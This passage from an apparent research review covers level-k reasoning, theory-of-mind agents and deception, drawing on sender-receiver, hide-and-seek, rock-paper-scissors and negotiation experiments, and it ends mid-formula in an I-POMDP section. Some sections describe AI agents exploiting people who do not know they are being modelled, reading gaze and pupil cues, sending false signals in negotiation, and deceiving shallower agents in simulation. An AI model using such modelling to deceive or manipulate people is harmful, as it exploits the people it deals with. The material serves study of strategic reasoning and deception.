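A level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe her, so she announces Normandy and attacks Calais. A level-2 sender expects the receiver to assume the opposite of what she says, so she announces Calais and attacks it. Both choose Calais because it is the better prize and they expect to fool the receiver. When sophisticated players are rare, a sophisticated German does best to defend Calais, because most senders will attack there. A sophisticated Allied commander foresees this and attacks Normandy. She picks whichever message leads the most common type of level-k German to defend Calais as well, so she lies if most of them are trusting and tells the truth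 if most of them assume the opposite.

This explains both puzzles. The sophisticated German loses without making a mistake, because his choice would have been right against most opponents. The sophisticated sender wins the smaller prize because competition from naive liars has made the larger one too hard to get. When sophisticated players are common on both sides, the outcome is the same as it would be without communication.

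Crawford also gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee along an easy main road or the terrible Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses the Huarong Road and is caught. Crawford places Cao Cao at level 2 and Kongming at level 3. A completely trusting general would have taken the main road and escaped. Cao Cao's deeper reasoning made him easier to deceive, because Kongming had correctly judged how deep it went.

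### Exaggeration in the laboratory

Experiments have tested the level-k part of this theory in games where the sender reports a fact rather than her own plans, and where the players' interests partly overlap. The results therefore don't test the prediction that a sophisticated liar settles for the smaller prize.

In *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009), the sender saw a secret number S from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a number from 1 to 5 as a message. The receiver then chose an action A, also from 1 to 5. He earned most when A equaled S, and the sender earned most when A equaled S + b. Both players knew the bias b, which was 0, 1 or 2 and varied from round to round. Their payoffs in points were

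receiver: 110 − 20·|S − A|^1.4

sender: 110 − 20·|S + b − A|^1.4

In this game a level-1 sender adds b to the true number. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts b, a level-2 sender adds 2b to make up for the subtraction, and so on. Suppose the secret number is 2 and b is 1, so that the sender wants the receiver to choose 3. The table shows what she earns from each message. (The receiver can't choose a number below 1.)

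| Message | Receiver believes it | Receiver subtracts 1 | Receiver subtracts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (level 0) | 90 | 57 | 57 |
| 3 (level 1) | 110 | 90 | 57 |
| 4 (level 2) | 90 | 110 | 90 |

With a trusting receiver, the level-2 sender earns 90 points, no more than she would have by telling the truth. Her exaggeration still hurts the receiver, who chooses 4 and earns 57 points instead of 110. An agent that overestimates how deeply a person reasons can thus do more harm than one that judges it correctly, while gaining less itself.

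When b was 0, senders almost always told the truth and receivers believed them. When b is 2, equilibrium predicts that messages carry no information and receivers ignore them and choose 3. In the experiment, messages still carried information about the secret number. Senders exaggerated in the direction that suited them (with b above 0, they sent a 1 in only 8% of 208 rounds), but less than the theory predicts. Receivers also trusted the messages too much. According to Crawford, their actions were on average higher than the best response to senders' actual behavior.

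Economists call this excess of truth "overcommunication". Cai and Wang found it earlier in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006), where receivers also relied on the messages more than they should in equilibrium. Yet senders and receivers both earned, on average, very close to what equilibrium predicts. The average sender did not profit from receivers' gullibility, probably because senders gave away more information than they had to.

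A sender who knew how these receivers actually behaved could have gained more from them. Wang and colleagues calculated the best response to that behavior. It matched level 2 when b was 1 and level 3 when b was 2, so further steps of reasoning would not have helped the sender. In both cases, it was also the best response to a level-1 receiver.

Better evidence about the sender could have helped receivers too. Wang and colleagues found by eye tracking that senders looked at their own payoffs more than at the receiver's, and looked too much at the payoffs for the secret number. Senders' pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies. Using both the messages and where senders looked, the researchers could identify the secret number about twice as often as equilibrium predicts. Receivers with these predictions would have earned 16–21% more, about 60% of the largest possible improvement.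 An AI system with a camera might be able to collect similar evidence about a person, though Wang and colleagues used a head-mounted tracker and describe their results as exploratory.

### Why senders tell so much truth

Senders may tell the truth because they dislike lying, or because they don't think far enough ahead to lie well. Their widening pupils fit either explanation, since both guilt and mental effort can dilate pupils. Wang and colleagues favor mental effort, because senders' eye movements matched the steps of reasoning their messages implied. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same excess truth-telling in Taiwan, but play came closer to equilibrium in a simpler version with three possible numbers. That also suggests difficulty is part of the cause.

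Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, compared the two explanations more directly, using teams of players who sent messages in strategic and non-strategic settings. In the strategic setting, the vast majority of truthful messages were best responses to the senders' beliefs, so most of these senders would have told the truth even if they had cared only about their earnings. An artificial sender would therefore gain little over them just by having no reluctance to lie. To do much better, it would need more accurate beliefs about its receivers.

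## Hide-and-seek and rock-paper-scissors: people against agents of known depth

In guessing and disclosure games, researchers have to infer from people's choices how deeply they reason. If people play against a program, researchers can set the program's depth of reasoning and see how people cope as it increases. In the experiments described here, people also play each opponent for dozens of rounds, so anyone who is losing has time to notice and change strategy.

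### How a k-ToM agent learns

In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play hide-and-seek against k-ToM agents. In each round, the agent hides behind a wall or a tree, and the person picks one to look behind. If the person finds the agent, the person gets a point. Otherwise, the agent gets the point.

The simplest agent, 0-ToM, attributes no thoughts to the person. It assumes that she looks behind the tree with some probability, which may drift over time, and it estimates this probability from her past choices. It stores the estimate as a number μ, which the function s(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)) converts into a probability, together with its uncertainty Σ about that number. After each round it revises both:

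Σ_new = 1 / [1/(Σ_old + σ) + s(μ_old)·(1 − s(μ_old))]

μ_new = μ_old + Σ_new·(a − s(μ_old))

In these formulas, a is 1 if she looked behind the tree and 0 if she looked behind the wall. The volatility σ represents how quickly the agent expects her habits to change. The term a − s(μ_old) is the prediction error. The more uncertain the agent is, the more strongly it reacts to this error.

An agent that starts at μ = 0 and Σ = 1, with σ = 0.1, at first puts the chance that she will look behind the tree at 50%. If she looks there three times in a row, its estimate rises to about 61%, then 68%, then 73%. If she then looks behind the wall, the estimate drops back to 61%, so one surprising choice cancels out the last two expected ones.

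With an estimate of p for the tree, the agent hides behind the wall with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(2p − 1)/β))

where the "temperature" β sets how often it departs from its best response. At p = 0.73 and β = 0.2, it picks the wall about 91% of the time.

A 1-ToM agent assumes that the person is a 0-ToM player who tracks where it hides. If it has hidden behind the tree three times in a row, a 0-ToM player would apply the calculation above and expect the tree again, so the agent hides behind the wall. It doesn't know in advance how quickly she learns (σ) or how randomly she acts (β), so it has to estimate both from how her choices follow its earlier moves.

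A 2-ToM agent also has to find out how deeply the person reasons. It assigns one probability to her being a 0-ToM player and another to her being a 1-ToM player. After every round it multiplies each probability by how likely that kind of player was to make the choice she made, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose it starts at 50% each, and a 0-ToM player would look behind the tree with probability 0.7 and a 1-ToM player with probability 0.3. If she looks behind the tree, the probability that she is a 0-ToM player rises to 70%. If she looks there again and the two likelihoods are the same as before, it rises to 84%. The agent also keeps re-estimating how she learns under each hypothesis, and it makes larger revisions under the more probable one.

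Deeper agents work the same way and consider every depth below their own. They have more hypotheses to compare but no more adjustable parameters, so a deeper model has no built-in advantage when researchers fit it to people's choices. On the level-k scale, 0-ToM is at level 1, 1-ToM at level 2 and 2-ToM at level 3.

In a separate simulation study, *Theory of Mind* (2014), Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau found that when k-ToM agents play hide-and-seek against each other, the deeper one wins. A 0-ToM agent's predictions of a 1-ToM opponent were almost always wrong. But even among machines, the winner's margin was largest when it was only slightly deeper than its opponent. The margin shrank as the gap in depth widened, because deeper agents had more to learn about their opponents and predicted them less accurately.

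### The same task as a game and as a gamble

In the experiment with people, Devaine and colleagues analyzed data from 26 participants, each of whom played 60-round games against four opponents. Three were the 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM agents, and the fourth was a random sequence that favored one option 65% of the time. Participants had 1.3 seconds for each choice.

Everyone faced all four opponents twice, once in a social frame and once in a gambling frame. In the social frame, they played hide-and-seek, and the instructions let them believe that they were playing against others in the room. In the gambling frame, they chose between two slot machines, only one of which paid in each round. The same kinds of program decided the winning option in both frames, and people were told in the same way which option had won.

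Devaine and colleagues measured earnings as correct choices minus incorrect ones. People earned an average of +1.79 per game in the social frame (about 31 correct choices out of 60) and −1.28 in the gambling frame (about 29). The difference is small but statistically clear (p = 0.002), and it emerged after about 15 rounds.

People earned less as the opponent's depth rose. In the social frame, they appeared to win against every opponent except 2-ToM, with which they broke even. In the gambling frame, they won against the random sequence, broke even with 0-ToM, and lost to 1-ToM and 2-ToM. The frame made the biggest difference against 1-ToM.

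People in the gambling frame lost, even though picking at random would have broken even on average. They tended to repeat their last choice and to pick the option that had just won. Both habits make sense if a slot machine follows a sequence that doesn't depend on the player. But a 1-ToM agent assumes that its opponent follows past winners. If the left machine has been paying, the agent predicts that the player will go left and puts the prize on the right. She may conclude from her loss that the sequence is more complicated than she thought and look for another pattern. Further losses teach her little unless she considers that the prize might be moving in response to her choices.

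Participants' later comments fit this account. Some said that the hiders were "responding to their own choices", while the slot machines "followed complex, predetermined, sequences". Participants' choices fit it too, since models with nested beliefs best explained play in the social frame, and models without them best explained play in the gambling frame.

People did no better against the random sequence in the social frame than in the gambling frame, which is evidence against the explanation that they simply tried harder against human opponents. Their scores on tests of working memory, self-control and empathy didn't predict their earnings. The order of play is a more serious problem. Everybody played hide-and-seek first, so tiredness could have contributed to the losses in the gambling frame.

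*Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* (Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau, 2020) later removed that problem by mixing the order of the games. It tested 24 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults. The non-autistic group again did better in the social frame, but only against 1-ToM and 2-ToM, the two agents that model a mind. Raising the most a player could earn in a game from 1 cent to $10 made no difference, though larger bonuses did change people's choices in the 11–20 game.

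The frame had no effect on the autistic group, who lost to 1-ToM and 2-ToM in both frames. They beat 0-ToM, though, while the non-autistic group only broke even with it. Most of the autistic group were best fitted by a model called "influence learning", a shortcut that adjusts for how one's own moves affect the opponent without representing the opponent's beliefs. In simulations, this shortcut beats 0-ToM and loses to deeper agents. The group that made less use of nested beliefs did better against the shallow learner, which further suggests that the best depth depends on the opponent.

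### Tracking an opponent's level

To adapt to an opponent, a player must be able to reason several steps ahead and also find out how many steps are needed. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) developed CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), a model of how people do this. They tested it on 553 people in nine versions of a game based on rock-paper-scissors, some against humans and some against programs.

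The model has three parts. First, it describes a level-0 player, who tends to repeat her own recent moves. Each move a has an "attraction" A(a), a running average of how often she has played it:

A_new(a) = A_old(a) + α·(I(a) − A_old(a))

I(a) is 1 for the move she just made and 0 for the others, and α sets how quickly older moves lose weight. Second, the model works out what players at higher levels would do by taking best responses to this tendency, with some random error at each step. Third, it tracks the player's belief B(k) that her opponent is at level k:

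B_new(k) = L(k)·B_old(k) / [sum of L(j)·B_old(j) over all levels j below her own maximum]

L(k) is the probability that a level-k opponent would have made the move the player just saw. The player then weights each level's predicted move by her belief that the opponent is at that level, and chooses the best response to the combined prediction. People differ in how strongly they react to evidence about the opponent's level, so the model includes a separate setting for the strength of that reaction.

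For example, suppose a player and her opponent have both mostly been throwing rock. A level-0 opponent will throw rock again. A level-1 opponent expects rock from her and throws paper. A level-2 opponent expects her to answer his rock with paper, so he throws scissors. If she considers the three levels equally likely, she has no reason to prefer any move.

Now he throws scissors. If opponents at each level make their typical move 80% of the time and each of the other two moves 10% of the time, her belief that he is at level 2 rises from 33% to 80%. As long as both histories remain mostly rock, she should expect scissors with a probability of 66% and each of the other two moves with a probability of 17%. Throwing rock then earns her an average of 0.66 − 0.17 = 0.49 points per round, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

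Buergi and colleagues tested how well people adapt by having them play against programs that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for a whole block of 40 rounds. People believed their opponents were human, and in a separate check they could not tell the programs from people. More than 95% adapted to their opponents to some degree, and about 80% adapted successfully to all three levels.

The researchers broke down scores by opponent for 86 people, who did better than chance against every level. Their score (wins minus losses, divided by the number of rounds) fell by about 0.06 for each level the opponent gained, or two to three points over a block of 40 rounds. People also took longer to respond when the model classified them at a higher level, as expected if extra steps take effort.

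The model estimated that 79% of people could reason up to level 3, which is deeper than most people go in one-shot number games. Repetition probably explains part of the difference, since 40 rounds of feedback let players discover a depth they wouldn't have tried in a single round. The estimate can't show how much deeper people could go, because none of the programs required more than level 3.

CHASE described people's choices better than simpler learning rules did, including rules that repeat rewarded moves or count the opponent's moves. People's beliefs also seemed to be spread over several levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy. Brain scans provide some evidence too, since a pattern of activity found in one group predicted when people in a second group would revise their beliefs about the opponent's level, with an average correlation of 0.67 between predicted and modeled revisions.

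### The Mod game

With only two or three possible moves, many strategies look alike to both the opponent and the researcher. Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge (2019), in *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, therefore used the Mod game, a larger relative of rock-paper-scissors. Two players each choose a number from 1 to 24. A player scores a point by choosing the number one above the other's, and 1 counts as one above 24. A player choosing at random would score in fewer than one round in 20.

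Sixteen students played 40 rounds, in two blocks of 20, against each of four agents. Three agents could use up to first-, second- or third-order theory of mind, and the screen showed the students which one they were facing. The fourth picked one of these orders at random every round, and the students weren't told its order. The agents were the kind that de Weerd and colleagues had used in their simulations. Agents of this kind act on a shallower prediction when a deeper one keeps failing.

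| Agent | Student's median wins out of 20 | Agent's median wins out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 16 | 0 |
| Second-order | 5 | 3 |
| Third-order | 3 | 2 |
| Random order | 1 | 1 |

The first-order agent was easy to beat. Suppose a student has just won with 24 against the agent's 23. The agent predicts that she will play 24 again and chooses 1, so she wins by choosing 2. In the next round it chooses 3 and she wins with 4. She can keep winning by adding two each round, and all 16 students chose that step more often than any other.

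This habit fails against a second-order agent. The agent predicts that she will choose 2 and plays 3, so to win she would have to choose 4, which is four above her last number. If she does, the agent's deepest prediction has failed and its confidence in that prediction halves. The agent may then switch to a shallower prediction, so the step that just won may not win again. This helps explain why students scored so much less against the deeper agents, though they still scored slightly more than the agents did.

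Veltman and colleagues estimated the students' strategies by comparing their choices with eight models. Against the first-order agent, first- and second-order reasoning were the most common. Against the third-order agent, the largest estimated shares were 23% for third-order and 21% for fourth-order reasoning. Fourth-order reasoning corresponds to level 5, far beyond what most people show in one-shot games. Students whose choices fitted the deeper models tended to score higher.

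That estimate calls for some caution, because 21% of 16 students is about three people. The circle of numbers may also have led the students to think in steps, such as "two further than last time". According to Veltman and colleagues, a zero-order player who thinks in steps looks like a first-order player who thinks in numbers, so the estimates may be one order too high.

The comparison also puts simple rules at a disadvantage. The model of a student who always adds two assumes that when she deviates, she is equally likely to choose any other number. Real students usually chose a number close to the one the rule predicts, and the theory-of-mind models capture this better. A simple rule with more realistic errors might have fitted the data just as well as those models.

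Unlike people in the other experiments, the students had read about theory of mind beforehand, knew the order of three of their opponents, and could take as long as they liked. Their average response time rose from 3.7 seconds against the first-order agent to 6.7 seconds against the third-order one, compared with a limit of 1.3 seconds in hide-and-seek. They did no better than chance against the random-order agent, but that agent was unpredictable as well as unlabeled, so the result doesn't show how much the labels helped.

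### People as a moving target

This table puts the three experiments on the level-k scale, which makes them easier to compare. The hide-and-seek results come from the social frame of the 2014 experiment, and the level-0 opponent in that game is the random sequence.

| Opponent's level | Hide-and-seek | Rock-paper-scissors | Mod game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | people won | people won | not tested |
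| 1 | people won | people won | not tested |
| 2 | people won | people won | people won easily |
| 3 | even | not tested | people slightly ahead |
| 4 | not tested | not tested | people slightly ahead |

People in these experiments adapted their play to the opponent, often within a few dozen rounds, and mostly in ways that earned them more. An agent that measured someone's depth only once and then stayed one step above it would soon be using an outdated estimate. This adaptation may also help explain why Georganas and colleagues found so little consistency in people's levels across games.

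The opponents differed in how much they adapted to the person. Those in the rock-paper-scissors experiment tracked past moves but never changed their level within a block, so a person who found the right response to that level could keep using it until the block ended. The agents in hide-and-seek learned about the person throughout the game, and 2-ToM also kept revising its estimate of the person's depth. In the 2014 experiment, 2-ToM was the only agent that people in the social frame failed to beat. But it was also the deepest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of greater depth from the effect of adjusting to the person.

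When people believed they had a thinking opponent, none of the agents clearly beat them, and added depth at most reduced their winnings to zero. The exception was the autistic group in the later hide-and-seek experiment, which lost to both 1-ToM and 2-ToM. Against non-autistic players, the agents won only in the gambling frame, and 1-ToM was deep enough for that. An agent gained more from these players not knowing it was modeling them than from extra depth. Someone who treats an adaptive AI system as a fixed tool may be in a similar position to the gamblers. However, a k-ToM agent only picks the best move for the current round. It doesn't plan how to influence what the person will do later.

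People have a limited ability to adapt, even to opponents that don't reason about them. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from 218 people who each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of seven bots. The bots followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time. When a bot's next move depended only on one player's previous move, people won 58–67% of rounds. When it depended on who had won the previous round, they won about 40%, and against the most complex pattern they did no better than the 33% expected by chance. The bots in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul) instead exploited regularities in people's moves, and people failed to outwit them within 300 rounds.

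Language models can be better than people at finding such patterns. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared how four language models from 2025 and 411 people played against 15 such bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the bots with fixed patterns, mainly because they found the patterns sooner.

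The researchers then searched for short programs that reproduced each player's choices. The program for people counted how often the opponent had made each move, while those for the three stronger models also used what had come before each move. None of the programs represented the opponent's beliefs about the player, which puts both people and models at level 1.

This level is much lower than the one Buergi and colleagues found for people in a similar game, possibly because the people facing the bots knew they were playing against programs and had been told the programs' strategies were fixed. They were more like the gamblers than the hide-and-seek players, and had little reason to consider what their opponent expected them to do. The language models gained their advantage by tracking richer patterns, without modeling their opponents any more deeply.

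## Negotiation over colored chips: where second-order modeling pays

Everyday influence usually differs from hide-and-seek and rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss. When two people negotiate a salary or divide chores, both can come out ahead, though each would like the larger share. An agent that models its partner well could find a deal that is better for both, take more for itself, or do some of each. Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade chips, lets researchers measure which of these happens.

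### The board, the chips and the hidden goals

Barbara Grosz, Sarit Kraus and colleagues introduced the game in 2004 to study how people and computer agents make decisions together. It has many versions. In the main version discussed here, two players start at the center of a five-by-five board of randomly colored tiles. Each player has four colored chips and a goal tile at least three steps away. To move onto a tile, a player must give up a chip of the same color. Both players can see the board and all eight chips, but neither knows the other's goal.

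A player earns 100 points for each step toward the goal, 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. Four random chips often don't fit any route, so the players trade. One proposes a new division of the chips. The other can accept it, make a counteroffer, or withdraw, in which case both keep what they had. Both players lose one point for each round of offers.

A chip that is useless to one player may complete the other's route, so a good trade can raise both scores. The players still compete over spare chips. Because the goals are hidden, each offer reveals something about what the player making it needs.

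### What one offer tells each kind of negotiator

Suppose an agent has one black, one white and two gray chips. It can take two of the three steps to its goal, for a score of 2 × 100 + 2 × 50 = 300 points. Its partner has three white chips and one gray. Swapping a gray chip for a white one would let the agent reach its goal and raise its score to 300 + 500 + 50 = 850. But the partner goes first and offers its gray chip for the agent's black one.

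A zero-order agent has learned from earlier games how often partners accept trades of various sizes, but it does not model the partner as trying to reach a location. The partner has asked to end up with three white chips and a black one, so the agent lowers its estimate of how likely the partner is to accept less. As a result, it rates every trade that would give it the white chip it needs as less likely to be accepted.

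A first-order agent calculates what the partner would gain from this trade under each goal the partner might have. It rules out any goal for which the gain is zero or negative. If the partner's goal were in the bottom left corner, the partner would gain only 50 points from the trade, but could have gained 150 by offering a white chip instead, so that goal is unlikely. If the goal were in the bottom right corner, the partner would gain 600 points, which makes that goal much more plausible. The partner probably needs the black chip and may be able to spare some white ones. The agent might now offer its black chip and both gray ones for two white chips, since three white chips would also take the agent to its own goal.

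A second-order agent also considers that the partner may be inferring its goal from its offers in the same way. The agent's goal could be on any of 12 tiles. In this example, one possible offer would rule out five of them and another would rule out only two. If the agent expects a well-informed partner to propose a trade that suits them both, it should make the more revealing offer. If it expects to do better by misleading the partner, it can exaggerate the value of the chips it already has. It can also make an offer it expects the partner to refuse, to draw out a particular counteroffer.

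The second-order agent is thus planning to influence its partner, which the k-ToM agents in hide-and-seek did not do. Whether this is manipulation depends on the offer, because the same reasoning can produce an honest or a false signal. *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge, 2015) emphasizes the honest use and compares it to interest-based negotiation, in which people let each other know what they need instead of only trading demands.

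### A first-order agent can lose to a simpler one

In simulations published in 2017, their group at the University of Groningen had agents of these three orders play 1,000 games in a row, each on a new board, after 200 practice games. The researchers also varied the agents' learning speed, which sets how much an agent changes its beliefs after each offer. A zero-order agent with a learning speed of zero repeats the same offer until its partner gives in.

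| Pairing | Who usually gained more | Did negotiations break down? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order and zero-order | the slower learner | yes, if neither adjusted |
| First-order and zero-order | the zero-order agent, if stubborn | no, unless a slow-learning first-order agent declined to open |
| First-order and first-order | generally the slower learner | at very low learning speeds, they did poorly |
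| Second-order and first-order | the second-order agent | no general breakdown |
| Second-order and second-order | about equal | no general breakdown |

Zero-order agents could do very well together. At a learning speed of about 0.2, a pair gained more than 400 points between them in an average of 4.4 turns. But each could usually gain more by adjusting less, and if both stopped adjusting, they never reached a deal.

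A first-order agent could prevent this kind of failure by taking the partner's goal into account. However, it often got the smaller share, because a stubborn zero-order partner could wait for it to make concessions. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where the player who reasons one step deeper wins, the first-order agent still gained from the deal but could end up with less than its partner.

Second-order agents did better than first-order partners regardless of who opened the negotiation, and for most combinations of learning speeds. Each agent assumed that its partner learned at the same speed as itself, but second-order agents kept their advantage even when this was wrong, so they did not need an accurate model of the partner's beliefs. Against zero-order partners, second-order agents did no better than first-order agents. A zero-order partner doesn't try to infer the agent's goal, so the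 agent has no such inference to influence.

When two second-order agents negotiated, the learning speed that gave each agent the highest score also produced the largest joint gain. This made cooperation more stable, because neither had a reason to become more stubborn at the other's expense. Yet their best joint gain was below that of the best zero-order pair, partly because they spent turns on offers they expected the other to refuse. The simulations did not go beyond second-order agents, but the group's earlier work on single-offer negotiations had found no further advantage from modeling beyond that level.

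### Unpredictable boards and rival bidders

A later study, *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), found a small advantage for third-order modeling as well. It used a version of the game with three players and no hidden goals. Two bidders simultaneously propose trades to the third player, the responder, who accepts whichever offer is better for her, or neither. Each bidder therefore has to predict what its rival will offer.

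Bidders don't know each other's order, so each keeps a confidence c in every order it can use. After a game, it updates that confidence according to how well the rival's offer fits:

c_new = (1 − λ)·c_old + λ·(value of the rival's offer / value of the rival's best offer)

Both values are the ones a rival one order lower would assign. The simulations set the learning speed λ to 0.1, so an offer worth half as much as the predicted best one lowers confidence from 1 to 0.95.

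The researchers varied how much changed between games. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, a zero-order bidder facing a zero-order rival gained 14.8 points on average, and a first-order bidder gained 16.8. When all three changed every game, the zero-order bidder gained nothing and the first-order bidder gained 22.0. Second- and third-order reasoning added further, mostly smaller benefits, and fourth-order reasoning added none.

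The jump from 2 points to 22 partly reflects how little the zero-order bidder could learn. It kept separate records for every board, and with about 300 quadrillion possible boards it almost never saw the same one twice, so it kept asking for all of the responder's chips and offering none. The zero-order agents in the 2017 simulations also faced a new board each time, but they grouped trades by the number of chips that changed hands, and they negotiated successfully. De Weerd and colleagues suggest that alternating offers gave those agents more chances to learn. Grouping trades is another likely reason, so first-order reasoning might lose much of its advantage over a zero-order bidder that grouped trades sensibly.

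The responder, who used no theory of mind, benefited most when the bidders reasoned more deeply. On the unchanging board, she gained 21.4 points when both bidders were zero-order and 28.1 when both were second-order, while each bidder's gain fell from 15.0 to 14.4. The second-order bidders foresaw each other's offers and had to be more generous to win her over. Third-order theory of mind helped only the bidder that used it. A person may therefore benefit when several deep-reasoning agents compete for her agreement, but that protection depends on the competition.

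### People negotiate with the agents

The Groningen group also tested its two-player agents on 27 students. Each student played 24 games, eight against each of the three orders, with a limit of six offers per game and 60 seconds per decision. The students knew that their partner was a computer program, but not that its depth would change. The researchers asked them to imagine being a corporation's attorney negotiating with a series of different clients. The agents learned within a game but started afresh in each new one.

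Students scored 60 points more than the zero-order agent and 50 points less than the first-order agent. Their scores did not differ significantly from the second-order agent's. The group's two accounts of the experiment use different point scales, so the direction of these gaps is more informative than their size. Games with the second-order agent tended to come closest to an efficient outcome, in which neither side could gain more without the other gaining less, and games with the first-order agent ended up farthest from it. Both sides generally gained from trading, and neither systematically exploited the other.

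Unlike in the simulations, where the first-order agent had received the smaller share against simpler programs, it did better than people, while the second-order agent lost its lead. The students' own depth of reasoning may explain why the second-order agent lost its lead. To estimate that depth, the researchers used a third-order agent to compare each offer with what agents of lower orders would have proposed. The students' offers looked more like first- and second-order reasoning than zero-order reasoning throughout. Their resemblance to second-order reasoning rose significantly within eight games when the partner was also second-order (p < 0.001).

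This matches the way people adapted in the competitive games, but here adapting seems to have helped both sides. Another possible explanation is that second-order agents open with offers that favor themselves, and students who simply responded with tough offers of their own might have looked second-order to the spectator too. The design also appears to have used each set of eight boards with only one agent, so some of the differences between agents could be due to the boards.

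Both sides generally gained about 15 points more when the agent made the first offer than when the student did. But students facing the second-order agent did better when they made the first offer, before the agent could set the terms.

### Language models reach agreement and miss the gains

The designers of these agents built the partner model into them, whereas language models have to form one from the conversation, if they form one at all. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had six models from 2025 play a version of Colored Trails against copies of themselves, with all information visible to both players. On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. The weaker player could have made helping worthwhile by giving chips for more of the partner's moves than it asked the partner to cover in return.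 In the main version without binding contracts, no model found a deal on these boards that left both players better off than not trading.

That failure could come from poor route planning as easily as from poor partner modeling. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audits the partner model directly. Agents from two model families held 160 negotiations about a job offer or a supply contract. Each negotiation covered five issues with five possible settings each, for 3,125 possible deals. Each side had a private table of how many points each setting was worth to it. On one issue, both sides wanted the same setting, so they only had to notice this to agree.

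The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of the negotiations, but their deals lost an average of 20.5% of the joint value available, and only 0.7% were efficient. They missed the best setting on the shared issue 76.6% of the time. Li and colleagues compared these results with deals picked at random from those both sides would accept, which would have lost 24.1% of the value. The agents did slightly better than this overall, but no better than chance at finding efficient deals or getting the shared issue right. People also tend to assume conflict where their interests agree, and so make similar mistakes.

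### Separating the message from the mind

Li and colleagues tested what the models had understood by questioning a model about fixed transcripts, changing one condition at a time. A model in the negotiator's position correctly named the partner's top priority among the five issues 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A model reading as an outsider did about as well (53.8%), so taking part in the negotiation gave no advantage.

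One test changed only the outside model's own table of points. The partner's words and offers stayed the same, so a model relying on that evidence should have given the same answer. The model's accuracy was 66.6% when its table matched the partner's preferences and 51.6% when the table was reversed. The model was partly projecting its own interests onto the partner, which can be mistaken for insight when their interests match. Rewriting the partner's messages in a firmer or softer tone shifted accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and describing the partner as senior or junior had no effect.

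Another question, one level deeper, was what the partner believed the negotiator's own top priority to be. The models' answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the models track what the conversation makes apparent to both sides better than they track the preferences behind it. The models also overestimated how well they had been understood, saying in 68.8% of cases that the partner had identified their true top priority.

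The 72.5% on second-order questions needs a cautious reading because a single model answered all the questions for both sides. It was predicting its own answer to a closely related question about the same transcript, and the two answers could often agree without much reasoning about a mind. The model would score higher on second-order questions than on first-order ones in a depth test that checked only for such agreement, even though the deals left a fifth of the value unclaimed.

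More accurate partner models were associated with slightly better deals. In the half of negotiations with the more accurate models, agents got the shared issue right 26.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% in the other half. The loss of joint value was almost the same, at 20.0% and 21.3%. The researchers measured accuracy only after the deals were done, so they could not tell whether greater accuracy had improved the deals. Giving some agents better information about their partner beforehand would be a more direct test.

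## Simulated deception: why a shallower agent cannot see through a deeper one

Nitay Alon, Peter Dayan and colleagues have used simulations to study how a deeper agent deceives a shallower one. In a simulation, researchers can set each agent's depth and read its beliefs directly in every round. When language models negotiate, researchers have to estimate what each side believes about the other. All the players in the simulated games are computer programs, so the results follow from the model's assumptions, which may not hold for people.

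### Planning with another agent's beliefs in mind

The games use a framework called the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP). Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi built it from an older model of a single agent that can't see the full state of the world (*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, 2011; first appeared in 2005).

In their example, an agent faces two doors. It loses 100 points if it opens the door hiding a tiger and gains 10 if it opens the door hiding a prize. Listening subtracts 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. With one choice left, opening a door has a higher expected score than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. A growl from the left raises its belief that the tiger is there from 50% to 85%, and a second growl from the left raises it to 97%.

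Now suppose a second agent can open the doors too. Whenever either agent opens one, the tiger moves to a random side, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. The first agent needs to predict when the second will open a door, which depends on what the second has heard.

In an I-POMDP, agent i therefore has beliefs about an "interactive state", which combines the world with the other agent, j:

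is = (s, θ_j)

Here s is the physical state, such as the tiger's side, and θ_j is j's type. A type consists of j's current beliefs and its fixed features, such as its possible actions, its senses and its rewards. Since j's beliefs may be about i, whose beliefs may be about j, this definition could go on forever. To avoid that, researchers build the states up from the bottom, as in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014):

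IS_(i,0) = S, and IS_(i,l) = S × M_(j,l−1) for l ≥ 1

S is the set of physical states, and M_(j,l−1) is the set of possible models of j up to level l−1. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 partners, and so on.

After acting and making an observation, agent i updates its belief as follows:

b_new(s′, θ_j′) = β · Σ b_old(s, θ_j) · P(a_j | θ_j) · T(s, a, s′) · O_i(s′, a, o_i) · Σ O_j(s′, a, o_j) · τ(b_j, a_j, o_j, b_j′)

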